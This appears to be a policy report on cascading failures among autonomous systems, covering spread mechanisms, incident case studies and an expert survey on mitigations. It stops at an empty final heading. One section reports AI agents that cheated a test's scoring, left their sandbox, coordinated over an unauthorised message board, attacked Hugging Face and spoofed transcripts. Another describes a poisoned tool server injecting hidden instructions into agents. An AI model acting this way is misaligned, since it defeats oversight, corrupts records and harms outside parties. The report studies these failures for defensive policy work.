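# National policy measures against cascading failures from interconnected autonomous systems

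## How can one autonomous system's failure bring down others?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include robot vacuum cleaners, trading programs, driverless cars and the controllers that balance electricity grids. AI agents are a newer kind, built on an AI model that plans tasks and uses software tools to carry them out. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, describes an agent's work as a loop in which the model plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and starts again.

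Interconnected autonomous systems use one another's services and react to one another's outputs, so a fault in one can stop many others. Experts have proposed national measures to reduce this risk, including certification, incident reporting and rules for backup. How much each can achieve depends on how failures spread.

In a cascading failure, a fault in one system causes others that depend on it or react to it to fail in turn. In *Governing Cascade Failures in Complex Social-Ecological-Technological Systems*, the legal scholar J.B. Ruhl (2020) gives the example of a blizzard that closes one major airport and strands travellers at another a thousand miles away. In a common-cause failure, many systems fail together because they share a component, supplier or model, without one bringing down the next. For example, if a bad update freezes every phone of one make on the same morning, cutting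 the connections between the phones would not help, because the fault did not spread from one to another.

### Two meanings of shutdown

"Shutdown" can mean the unplanned loss of a service or the deliberate switching off of a system. Engineers and lawyers have good reason to distinguish the two, but both may affect dependent systems in the same way. A hospital's ordering program that gets no reply from the stock database stalls whether the database crashed or a technician turned it off.

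A deliberate shutdown can start the cascade it was meant to stop. Ruhl illustrates this with the 2019 ransomware attack that froze Baltimore's municipal servers and delayed property sales and bill payments across the city. Switching off a server network to save the servers, Ruhl argues, would also hurt every system that relies on them. A shutdown still makes sense when a faulty system does more damage running than stopped, or when something else can take over its work.

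### Four routes of spread

A failure spreads most simply when other systems depend on the failed system's service. For example, a power station's failure can bring down the regional grid, which stops the water pumps and then the wastewater plants. This dependence is physical, but it can also be logical, as when one program needs another's answer. *Looking Forward* (2025) lists both kinds among the causes of cascades in power grids and networks of connected devices. Because the damage spreads along the links between systems, an operator who knows those links can cut them before a failure. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) accordingly recommends looking for functions that only one agent can perform and that have no backup.

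A service can also keep running but deliver the wrong thing, which is harder to spot. Reid and colleagues give the example of an employee who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in plain prose but leaves out the departure city. The booking agent makes its usual assumption that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had filled in a form, the empty field would have stopped the booking. Reid and colleagues also cite an experiment by Barrak on a chain of three agents (a planner, an executor and a critic). A flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

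A failure can spread between autonomous systems when one reacts automatically to another's output, even if neither depends on the other. In 2013 a false report on the Associated Press's hijacked Twitter account apparently set off trading programs, then further programs that reacted to those trades, and the S&P 500 briefly lost about $130 billion in value. Ruhl observes that every part of the network worked as its designers intended, so there was no faulty part to repair afterwards. A similar chain of reactions could also disrupt physical equipment. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025) sketches a scenario in which autonomous agents' bids in an energy market overload control software and then destabilise the grid.

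When a system fails, its load shifts to the others sharing the resource, which can overload them too. Suppose three servers each run at 70% of capacity and one fails. The other two must now carry 105% each, so both fail. Had all three been running at 60%, the remaining two would have carried 90% each and kept running. Ruhl explains that in a large network, many points absorb the extra load and pass it along until it reaches a weak one, perhaps far from the original fault. An operator cannot follow such a failure link by link and may have no option except to switch off the whole network. Systems that are working properly can also exhaust a shared resource. In a simulation by Piatti and colleagues, fifteen language models had to manage a common resource without using it up. Only the most advanced had even partial success, and the best survival rate was below 54%. The models tested, including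 GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus among the better ones, are now old, so the result demonstrates the mechanism but is weak evidence of the survival rate with current models.

The remaining route is a shared component, the source of common-cause failures. Organisations often run many copies of an agent from one specification, and Reid and colleagues point out that all the copies then share any flaw, whereas independently minded employees would not. A backup built on the same model may also have the flaw. In their hypothetical example, many firms connect their agents to a public server of software tools. An attacker alters one tool so that its replies contain hidden instructions, and within hours agents at dozens of unrelated organisations are following them. Some of those agents then pass the instructions on to partner firms, turning the common-cause failure into a cascade.

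*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) sorts 17 risks into seven groups. The risks come from existing research and from two imagined scenarios, an electricity grid run by AI agents and a welfare administration.

| Group | Risks | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Inadequate communication; observation sensitivity; uncontrollable communication | Agents exchange too little, overreact to small changes, or exchange signals that people cannot follow |
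| Start-up | Initial signal propagation | An early mistake shapes later decisions |
| Limit | Collective quality deterioration; strong coupling; herding behaviour; strategic misalignment | Over time, agents settle into a harmful common pattern |
| Exit | Emergent distrust | Agents withdraw, and the system works worse or collapses |
| Coalition-building | Echo chambers; power imbalance; tacit collusion | Some agents work against the others or steer them |
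| Resource management | Mismanagement of shared resources; discriminatory resource allocation | Agents waste a resource or divide it unfairly |
| Complexification | Unpredictable evolution; lack of system-level safety; chaotic negative behaviour | Simple faults combine into larger ones |

Several of these are not ordinary cascades. Tacit collusion, for example, can continue for years without disruption. The exercise was also exploratory, so the list does not include estimates of how likely each risk is. Two entries are still important for policy. Exit risk is another form of the shutdown problem, because the withdrawal of some agents, even for sound reasons, can bring down the rest of the system. "Lack of system-level safety" means that individually safe agents can form an unsafe whole, either because they interact in unforeseen ways or because something unexpected spreads through a known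 connection.

### The arithmetic of spread

Suppose each failure causes R further failures on average. One first failure then leads to R failures in the next round, R² in the round after that, and so on. If R is below 1 the rounds shrink, and the total for each first failure is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

Engineers apply the same idea to power lines. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) defines the quantity as the average number of "children" outages for each parent outage. According to *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021), a cascade dies out, often quickly, when the average is below 1. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit, and failures can continue until the network has no working parts left.

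Take a country with ten first failures a year.

| First failures | R | Failures per first failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 5 | 50 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 5 | 25 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 20 | 200 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 20 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 4 | 40 |

At R = 0.8, halving the number of first failures reduces total failures as much as cutting R by 0.2. At R = 0.95, cutting R by 0.2 is much more effective, leaving 40 failures, compared with 100 if first failures are halved. Below R = 0.8, halving first failures is more effective. These comparisons don't include cost, and either measure could be the more expensive one.

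Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, examined 10,942 automatic power-line outages that a large North American utility recorded over 14 years. They grouped outages less than an hour apart into one cascade, and counted a new generation within a cascade after any gap of more than a minute. By this method, R, the average number of further outages each outage leads to, was 0.28, and 84% of cascades ended in the first generation. At that rate, ten first-generation outages lead to about 14 in total. Halving the first-generation outages would cut the total to about 7, while lowering R by 0.2 would cut it to about 11. For a grid like this one, a given improvement in preventing first outages would therefore, on average, reduce the total more than the same improvement in limiting their spread.

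But R varies with conditions. In the same data it was 0.36 for cascades that began in the peak hours of the late afternoon and evening, against 0.25 at other times, and 0.55 for weather-related cascades, against 0.13 for the rest. The weather comparison probably overstates the difference. Dobson and colleagues warn that a storm can knock out several lines independently within an hour, and the method counts these outages as spread. They also classed a cascade as weather-related if any one of its outages had a weather code, which gives long cascades more chances to qualify. Even allowing for this, an average taken over calm days is a poor guide to how failures spread when the grid is under stress.

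*Self-organized model of cascade spreading* (2010) notes that the formula 1/(1 − R) assumes that each failure produces its successors independently and that the supply of systems is infinite. The formula also ignores the layout of the network and how its operators respond. Ruhl's survey of the network research suggests that layout matters a great deal, because a small "vulnerable set" of points, usually in dense and heavily loaded areas, starts a disproportionate share of the large cascades. R can therefore be far above 1 in a few places even when its average is low.

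Measuring R, the average number of further failures each failure causes, within a single sector can hide failures that spread between sectors. For example, each failure in either the electricity or telecommunications sector might cause an average of 0.5 further failures in its own sector and 0.6 in the other. A supervisor who looks at only one sector would measure R = 0.5 and expect the cascade to die out. Across both sectors, however, each failure causes an average of 1.1 others, so the cascade can keep growing.

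Nobody seems to have a usable value of R for AI agents yet. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes measures such as how many steps an error travels ("propagation depth") and how widely it reaches ("cascade radius"). There may be little to measure so far. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms and found that in mid-2026 organisations rarely linked their agents to one another by design. Any claim that networks of AI agents are close to R = 1, or safely below it, is a guess for now.

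### What a policy can change

A policy can lower two quantities in the model, the number of first failures and R. The model leaves out how long failures last, so a one-hour outage and a one-week outage each count as one failure, though the harm differs enormously. Faster recovery is therefore a third aim. It can also reduce spread. For example, a phone mast with a four-hour battery keeps working through a three-hour power cut but fails in a five-hour one.

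Ruhl reaches a similar division (prevention, response and recovery) and adds the monitoring and prediction that all three need. The tools come from network science. Operators can install spares for the most connected parts, link weak parts to strong ones, give hospitals and other vital users a supply independent of the main network, cut links during a cascade, and repair from the edge of the failed area outwards. Most of these tools have drawbacks. A direct link between two networks relieves everyday overload but can spread failure in a crisis, and cutting off a district to save the grid leaves that district without power. Much of the support for these tools comes from simulations and from purely technical networks such as power grids, and Ruhl concedes that using them in wider social and economic systems is a different challenge.

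National proposals fall into six families:

- Certification is a formal finding, before or during use, that a system meets a stated standard.
- Auditability means keeping records, and giving access to them, from which an outsider can reconstruct what a system did and why.
- Incident reporting is a duty or channel for telling an authority about failures that caused harm.
- Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm caused to others.
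- Public education teaches people who use or work with autonomous systems to recognise a failure and cope with it.
- Rules for shutdown and backup settle who may switch a system off, when, and what takes over its work.

A firm can adopt a version of most of these on its own, but it has little incentive to do enough. At R = 0.8, each initial failure leads to five failures in total, and if the other four happen to other parties, the firm that could have prevented them bears only a fifth of the damage. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that one organisation controls entirely, agents that several organisations run under agreed rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no common authority. A single firm can see and correct the whole system only in the first setting. On the open internet, no one has the authority to issue identities to agents or to enforce a deliberate shutdown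 across every firm that runs them.

A government can require competing firms to report their failures to a single body, set mandatory standards for suppliers, make firms pay for the damage they cause to others, and order a disconnection that harms one company to protect the rest. Ruhl sees the appeal of giving this work to a single strong authority, since dispersed decisions could come too late. But Ruhl doubts that centralisation is enough, because local events can start a national cascade and a duty to consult other agencies during one may make it worse. In automated trading, where failures spread in fractions of a second, officials would have to decide the response in advance and build it into the network.

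## What have actual incidents shown about how failures spread?

Five incidents between 2010 and 2026 are documented in enough detail to trace how a failure reached many systems: a stock market crash, a faulty security update, a cloud outage, a fleet of stalled robotaxis and an attack by AI agents. The first four happened during normal operation. The attack began in a company's internal tests, which ran with reduced safeguards, but it reached another company's systems.

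These five cases are a small, non-random sample, so they cannot show how common cascades are or give a value for R, the average number of further failures each failure causes. Each became known because it was large or public enough that somebody had to explain it, while failures that stop after a step or two are rarely reported. The cases are better evidence of how failures spread, though this evidence also calls for some caution because, in every case except the stock market crash, much of it comes from the company whose system failed. Only the robotaxis and the attacking agents involved modern AI.

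### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary of the US market regulators' joint report. At 2:32 pm on the day of the crash, when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures whose price follows the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It finished in 20 minutes, though the same company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts.

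High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the first contracts and soon began selling them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the selling program sped up. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, a program set to sell 9% of the volume sells 900. If traders raise the volume to 20,000 by passing the same contracts back and forth, it sells 1,800, even though there are no new buyers. In one stretch of about 15 seconds, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. Other firms bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which pushed down the stock market too.

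In the May 2010 flash crash, the E-Mini lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover, even though the selling program ran for about six more minutes. Many individual shares kept falling, however, because trading firms had automatic pauses of their own, which protected each firm but together removed the buyers from parts of the market. Some trades went through at a penny a share and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

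Before the sale, certification could have required selling programs to take account of price. But it would have had to test how other programs reacted, because this one did what its designers intended. During the crash, a halt covering futures and shares together might have prevented the worst of the fall in share prices, and regulators soon added halts for single shares. Auditability helped only afterwards. The regulators' staffs published preliminary findings after 12 days and full findings after almost five months, according to the dates in CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Even then, the cause remained in some dispute. The two commissions expressed no view on their staffs' conclusions in CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), and Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the conclusions did not convince everyone in the business.

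### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers and watches for attacks. On 19 July 2024 it released a routine update that crashed Windows machines, as its *Executive Summary* (2024) acknowledged. According to SecurityWeek's summary of the company's findings, the inputs that CrowdStrike's checking program had approved did not match those that the software on customers' machines received. That software therefore tried to read data that was not there, a case that no test had covered.

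The CrowdStrike outage was a common-cause failure, since every machine that crashed had received the same file. Linux and macOS machines did not use the file and kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows systems crashed each time they restarted.

CrowdStrike soon told customers that machines still running were no longer at risk, but repairing the others was slow. Its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of the company's Windows sensors were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, ten days after the update. The count normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so 99% is close to full recovery.

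A better test before release could have prevented the failure, and releasing the update in stages would have limited it. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the machines and noticed the crashes before going further, about 80,000 would have failed instead of 8 million. A backup computer would have helped only if it did not use the same file. Certifying the product only when it first went on sale would have missed the fault, which arrived later in an update.

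### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. Its outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began when two automated processes interfered with each other. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the sequence in unusual detail.

DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services rely on. To reach it, they look up its address in the domain name system, the internet's address book. One AWS program draws up plans for the addresses, and three others apply them independently. That night, one of the three was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was current, but by the time it applied the plan to DynamoDB's main address in the Northern Virginia region, the plan was out of date and overwrote a newer one. Another of the three was clearing out old plans at the time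 and deleted the outdated plan that was now in use. This left the address record empty, and the automation could not repair it.

AWS had installed three such programs so that the service would survive the loss of one, but this redundancy also made the conflict possible.

The failure first spread through dependence on DynamoDB. EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers, has to check in every few minutes with each physical machine it manages, and those checks needed the database. Without them, the machines' registrations gradually expired. When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 am, EC2's management system tried to renew so many registrations at once that they timed out before it could finish, and it had to queue them again. AWS had no established procedure for this. After engineers cleared that queue, a backlog of network settings built up, and new servers started without working connections.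 Automatic health checks then took functioning equipment out of service, which left some customers with too little capacity to handle their load.

AWS's customer support site failed in a different way. It had switched to another region as planned, and its designers had built it to keep working if an account database didn't respond. But the database sent invalid responses, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

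The main part of the Amazon outage lasted about 14 and a half hours, although engineers repaired the original fault after 2 hours and 37 minutes. The after-effects of that fault caused nearly 12 hours of the disruption, and some data clusters stayed down until early on 21 October. Outside Amazon, the outage crippled the messaging service Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

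Engineers ended the cascade largely by restricting the automation. At 4:14 am they limited incoming work and began restarting parts of EC2's management system. At 9:36 am they disabled the automatic removal of equipment that failed health checks, which resolved the connection errors. Afterwards, AWS switched off the address automation worldwide until it could fix the fault.

Testing each address program separately would probably have missed the conflict, which depended on the timing of two of them. A test of recovery under heavy load had a better chance of exposing the EC2 problem. AWS has since said it is building one, along with a limit on how much capacity a health check can remove. Customers who kept copies of their data in other regions could use them, although the copies fell out of sync with Northern Virginia. But some customers of Redshift, a data analysis service, could not log in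 to it in any region for about an hour and a half, because Redshift relied on a login service in Northern Virginia.

### The stalled Waymo cars of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo, which runs robotaxis there, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. A car that is unsure may ask a remote employee for confirmation and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

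The cars got stuck because they all needed the same remote staff at the same time, not because one car made another malfunction. Such a queue can grow long even when demand is only slightly too high. For example, if the staff can answer 100 requests a minute and 110 arrive each minute, 600 cars will be waiting after an hour, and the last will wait six minutes. (Waymo has not disclosed the real capacity.) Waiting cars also blocked other robotaxis. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard for a remote assistance system that treats each car as independent.

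Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of its two state regulators, that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The total includes stops in ordinary traffic, so it overstates the number caused by dark signals.

The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, instead reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently counting each stop as a separate car. Its figure of at least 63 manual retrievals agrees with the filing, since 63 is just under 4% of 1,593. SFCTA also reported that at least three cars got in the way of emergency crews. They held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed the fire crews sent to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

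Requests began to rise well above normal at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Nine minutes earlier, the mayor had texted the company's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). The chief executive did not confirm the suspension to the mayor by text until 8:24 pm. Suspending the service did not clear the streets at once, because a stopped robotaxi is still an obstacle and the cars had to pull over or drive back to a depot.

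A permit condition could have taken effect earliest, by requiring Waymo to show beforehand that its remote staff could handle a blackout. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the engineer Philip Koopman argues that regulators should now demand such proof for an earthquake, and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote operations. Waymo told the Commission that the event raised no safety issue for the Commission to address in its current rulemaking. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests, which might have led to an earlier suspension, and a way to mark a blackout area so that cars send fewer requests.

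It is unclear whether these changes are enough. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reported that Waymo cars were again involved in gridlock on 4 July 2026, after which the mayor called for statewide emergency standards. This gridlock happened during a holiday crowd rather than a blackout, so it did not directly test the December fixes.

Reporting came too late to affect the event and was incomplete for weeks. On 9 January, Waymo's representative refused to tell the Commission how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). The company voluntarily released the figure three weeks later but reserved the right to withhold such data in future.

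### The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing its models' cybersecurity skills. Models working under reduced safeguards left their isolated test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

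*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what three outside researchers found during six days at OpenAI. Two work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In a summary, Greenblatt traces the episode to cheating. The agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scoring program to accept it.

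About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart shared information on an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's figures in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

The numbers alone are not enough to tell why 700 agents behaved alike. Some may have picked up the plan from the board, as in a cascade. But OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to a single research model, and copies of one model could also have reached the same plan separately, as in a common-cause failure. Closing the board would have stopped the agents that learned the plan from others, but done little about those that would have reached it on their own.

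OpenAI was slow to understand what its agents had done. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that, after an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials involved and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Only then did OpenAI discover that its own agents were behind the attack. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported that the behaviour had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months earlier, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had failed to act on several warning signs.

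A duty to report near misses might have alerted an outsider to those signs in time, if OpenAI's staff had recognised them. Monitoring could have helped during the attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the guardrails on the company's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, OpenAI already had a suitable safeguard but had not applied it to the tests. According to noze's account of the investigation, 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed, so investigators need some records that the agents cannot alter.

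The independent evidence covers only part of the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited the outside researchers to events from 7 to 13 July, while the web version of the report by Wijk and colleagues gives 26 June as the start. Neither period includes May, when the behaviour first appeared. Because the agents were taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards, the incident is good evidence that agents can coordinate an attack, but not of how often they would do so in ordinary use.

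### How the routes compare

| Case | Main route of spread | What made it worse | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock market, 2010 | Programs reacted to one another's trades | Firms' separate pauses removed buyers | About half an hour |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Machines shared a faulty file | Crashed machines kept restarting and crashing | Ten days to reach about 99% recovery |
| AWS, 2025 | Services depended on one database | Queues overloaded, and health checks removed sound equipment | About 14.5 hours |
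| Waymo, 2025 | Cars overloaded the same remote staff | Waiting cars blocked roads and one another | Service resumed the next day in most areas |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Agents shared information, and perhaps a common model's tendencies | The company missed earlier warnings | Several days |

In three of the five cases, a precaution that made sense for one unit did harm when many units took it at once. It makes sense for a trading firm to pause when prices look wrong, for a cloud service to stop using a machine that seems faulty, and for a robotaxi to ask remote staff before crossing a dark junction. Someone testing any of these units alone would have approved of the precaution. The harm appears only when many units are tested under the same stress, and perhaps only when they share something scarce, such as buyers, spare capacity or remote staff.

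The cases also differ in how much time they left for a response. The E-Mini's steep fall lasted less than five minutes, so only an automatic halt could have interrupted it. AWS engineers needed 50 minutes to identify the fault, and Waymo took about 55 minutes to suspend its service after requests surged. That is enough time for trained staff with a plan, but hardly enough for a regulator who has to wait for a report. At OpenAI, the warning signs appeared weeks before the damage. Judging by the published accounts, it is the only one of the five cases in which a report could plausibly have reached an authority in time.

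## Which measures do AI experts rate most effective against disruption of critical sectors?

AI experts rate incident reporting above every other measure against disruption of critical sectors, although a report could plausibly have warned an authority in time in only one of those five cases. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer et al., 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 measures and four risks, including disruption of critical sectors. For that risk, 91% agreed that incident reporting, combined with the sharing of security information, would be effective. Risk assessments before a model's release followed at 82%, and outside audits at 79%.

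All 27 measures are duties for companies that develop large general-purpose AI models, the kind that AI agents run on. The ranking can help a government choose among rules for those companies, but it doesn't show whether they would do more good than measures that weren't on the list, such as stricter liability for robotaxi operators.

### How the survey worked

Uuk and colleagues selected measures they judged promising from academic papers, company policies and government documents. In June 2024, 15 people attending a conference of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in California rated an earlier list of 37 measures, and a workshop there helped refine the list. The team invited 303 experts to the main survey in August, and 76 (25%) replied.

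Respondents rated each measure separately against four risks: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. They used a five-point scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", to rate whether the measure would effectively reduce the risk. They could also answer "I don't know" or, if they thought the science or technology was not ready, "not feasible". Disruption of critical sectors meant disruption of digital or other critical infrastructure, including by cyberattacks. This definition includes both cascading failures and disruptions that do not spread.

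Respondents then picked the ten measures that they thought would together do most to reduce the risks of general-purpose AI. The picks can produce a different order from the ratings, because an expert may rate all 27 measures as effective but can pick only ten, and has less reason to pick measures that overlap. For example, someone who has already picked outside audits may see little to gain from giving independent researchers similar access. The ten measures had to work against all four risks, so only the ratings are specific to critical sectors.

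### The order for critical sectors

In the table, "agree" combines the "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree" ratings for critical sectors. The last column gives the share of respondents who put the measure among their ten for all four risks.

| Measure | Agree | Strongly agree | Among the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 91% | 58% | 55% |
| Risk assessment before release | 82% | 36% | 53% |
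| Outside assessment of a company's own testing | 79% | 36% | 45% |
| Outside audit of the model before release | 79% | 34% | 64% |
| Advanced model access for vetted researchers | 75% | 37% | 39% |
| Risk-focused company governance | 74% | 37% | 49% |
| Restrictions on risky capabilities | 72% | 47% | 41% |
| Risk limits that trigger a halt | 72% | 46% | 45% |
| Whistleblower protection | 72% | 45% | 54% |
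| A large share of staff and computing for safety | 71% | 38% | 41% |
| Basic access for vetted researchers | 71% | 36% | 36% |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 68% | 33% | 42% |
| Sharing safety cases with a regulator | 67% | 21% | 30% |
| Disclosing to a regulator how decisions are made | 67% | 33% | 32% |
| Training against adversarial attacks | 64% | 30% | 33% |
| Safety drills | 64% | 29% | 16% |
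| Advanced information security | 63% | 38% | 41% |
| Identity checks on customers | 62% | 30% | 29% |
| Ban on high-stakes uses | 61% | 33% | 46% |
| Risk assessment before training | 61% | 20% | 34% |
| Release in stages | 59% | 26% | 41% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 57% | 25% | 32% |
| Careful selection of training data | 51% | 24% | 33% |
| Limits on customers' further training of the model | 46% | 20% | 24% |
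| Registration of large training runs | 42% | 17% | 18% |
| Removal of specific capabilities ("unlearning") | 37% | 11% | 9% |
| Training the model to be harmless | 37% | 7% | 17% |

Incident reporting clearly leads, with 69 supporters to 62 for the runner-up. Exact ranks mean little in the middle of the table, where the six measures from risk-focused governance to basic researcher access each have between 54 and 56 supporters.

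Experts rate the leading measures lower against some other risks. Across the four risks, agreement ranges from 70% to 91% for incident reporting, 70% to 86% for assessments before release and 62% to 87% for outside audits. Agreement is lowest on harmful bias for incident reporting and on harm to democratic processes for audits. Experts rate both measures about as high against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers as against disruption of critical sectors, or higher.

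Incident reporting still ranks first when only strong agreement is counted, but restrictions on risky capabilities move up to second, with 36 people strongly in favour, against 26 for outside audits. Of the measures, these restrictions address autonomous systems most directly. They would limit a model's ability to set itself new goals, carry out long tasks or use tools such as web browsing, and so reduce the number of other systems that a faulty agent could reach. But these abilities also make an agent useful, and respondents did not have to weigh that loss of usefulness.

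"I don't know" answers also lower the scores of some measures, because they count against agreement just as much as a "no". About a fifth of respondents answered "I don't know" for information security. If these answers were excluded, agreement would be 80% for information security and about 85% for outside audits, and the gap between them would shrink from 16 points to less than 5. For unlearning, 30% did not know, so its low score reflects unfamiliarity as well as doubt.

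### Reasons for and against the leading measures

Respondents could explain their ratings, and they wrote about 120 pages of comments. Uuk and colleagues used an AI model to help find patterns in these comments and shorten the summaries, which people then reviewed. The summaries seldom give the number of experts who made a point, so this report can often say only "many" or "several".

Many experts compared incident reporting to the systems that airlines and aviation authorities use. Several wanted prompt reports that include near misses, so that others can correct a weakness before it causes harm. Some added that companies need clear procedures and a reason to report. One expert warned of information overload, since an authority that receives thousands of minor reports may overlook the one that matters. A rule that brings in more near misses increases this risk.

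The 91% also applies to a broader measure than ordinary incident reporting. It combined reports of harm and near misses with intelligence about cyber threats, to be shared with "appropriate stakeholders such as select governments". Because the definition of the risk included cyberattacks, some respondents may have thought mainly of warnings about attackers. A duty to report only accidental failures might have scored lower.

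The case for outside audits is that an auditor has less reason than the developer to overlook a problem. Many experts wanted auditors to red-team the model, which means deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses. They also noted that auditors have no standard methods for evaluating these models, and that it is hard to find auditors who are both independent and expert when much of the expertise is inside the companies. Some experts added that audits alone may not be enough for complex or systemic risks. That objection is especially serious for cascading failures, because an audit of a single model would not reveal a conflict between two programs like the one that caused the 2025 Amazon outage.

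Experts generally regarded risk assessment before release as good practice, particularly when specialists in the field at risk help. Several doubted that companies would assess their own models fairly, since a company that has paid to develop a model wants to release it. Others pointed out that no assessment can foresee every risk. Assessment before release can also come at the wrong time, as in the Hugging Face attack, where the kind of test that an assessment requires caused the harm. Outside assessment of a company's testing, which received 79%, might have worked better in that case, provided that the assessors examined the security of the tests as well as their results.

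Uuk and colleagues conclude that experts had less trust in measures that rely on a company's internal processes without independent oversight. The figures for critical sectors only partly support this. Risk-focused governance, which includes board risk committees and internal audit teams, scored 74%, slightly above whistleblower protection, and came fifth in the choice of ten.

### Whistleblower protection and safety drills

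Whistleblower protection scored 72% for critical sectors, ranking ninth, but it came third in the choice of ten. The measure would require companies to set up safe channels for raising concerns, promise not to retaliate and avoid contracts that forbid criticism. Supporters valued it as a way for outsiders to learn about risks that a company overlooks because of its own biases. It could also help where incident reporting is weakest, since a company may not report a failure that makes it look bad, but both measures depend on someone inside the company recognising the danger.

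Safety drills, in which a company practises its emergency plan, received 64% for disruption of critical sectors but came second to last, at 16%, when experts chose ten measures against that and three other risks. Their comments suggest this is because they generally thought drills effective against sudden emergencies but less suited to slow developments such as bias, for which it is hard to stage a realistic exercise. The ratings for the other risks follow the same pattern, with 63% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, 43% for harm to democratic processes and 34% for harmful bias.

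The 64% figure is therefore the better guide for a government concerned with cascades. It may even be too low, since about 16% of respondents answered "I don't know". Drills prepare people for recovery, which few other measures on the list address. A realistic exercise might have exposed Amazon's missing recovery procedure or Waymo's shortage of remote staff.

### How well the ranking holds up

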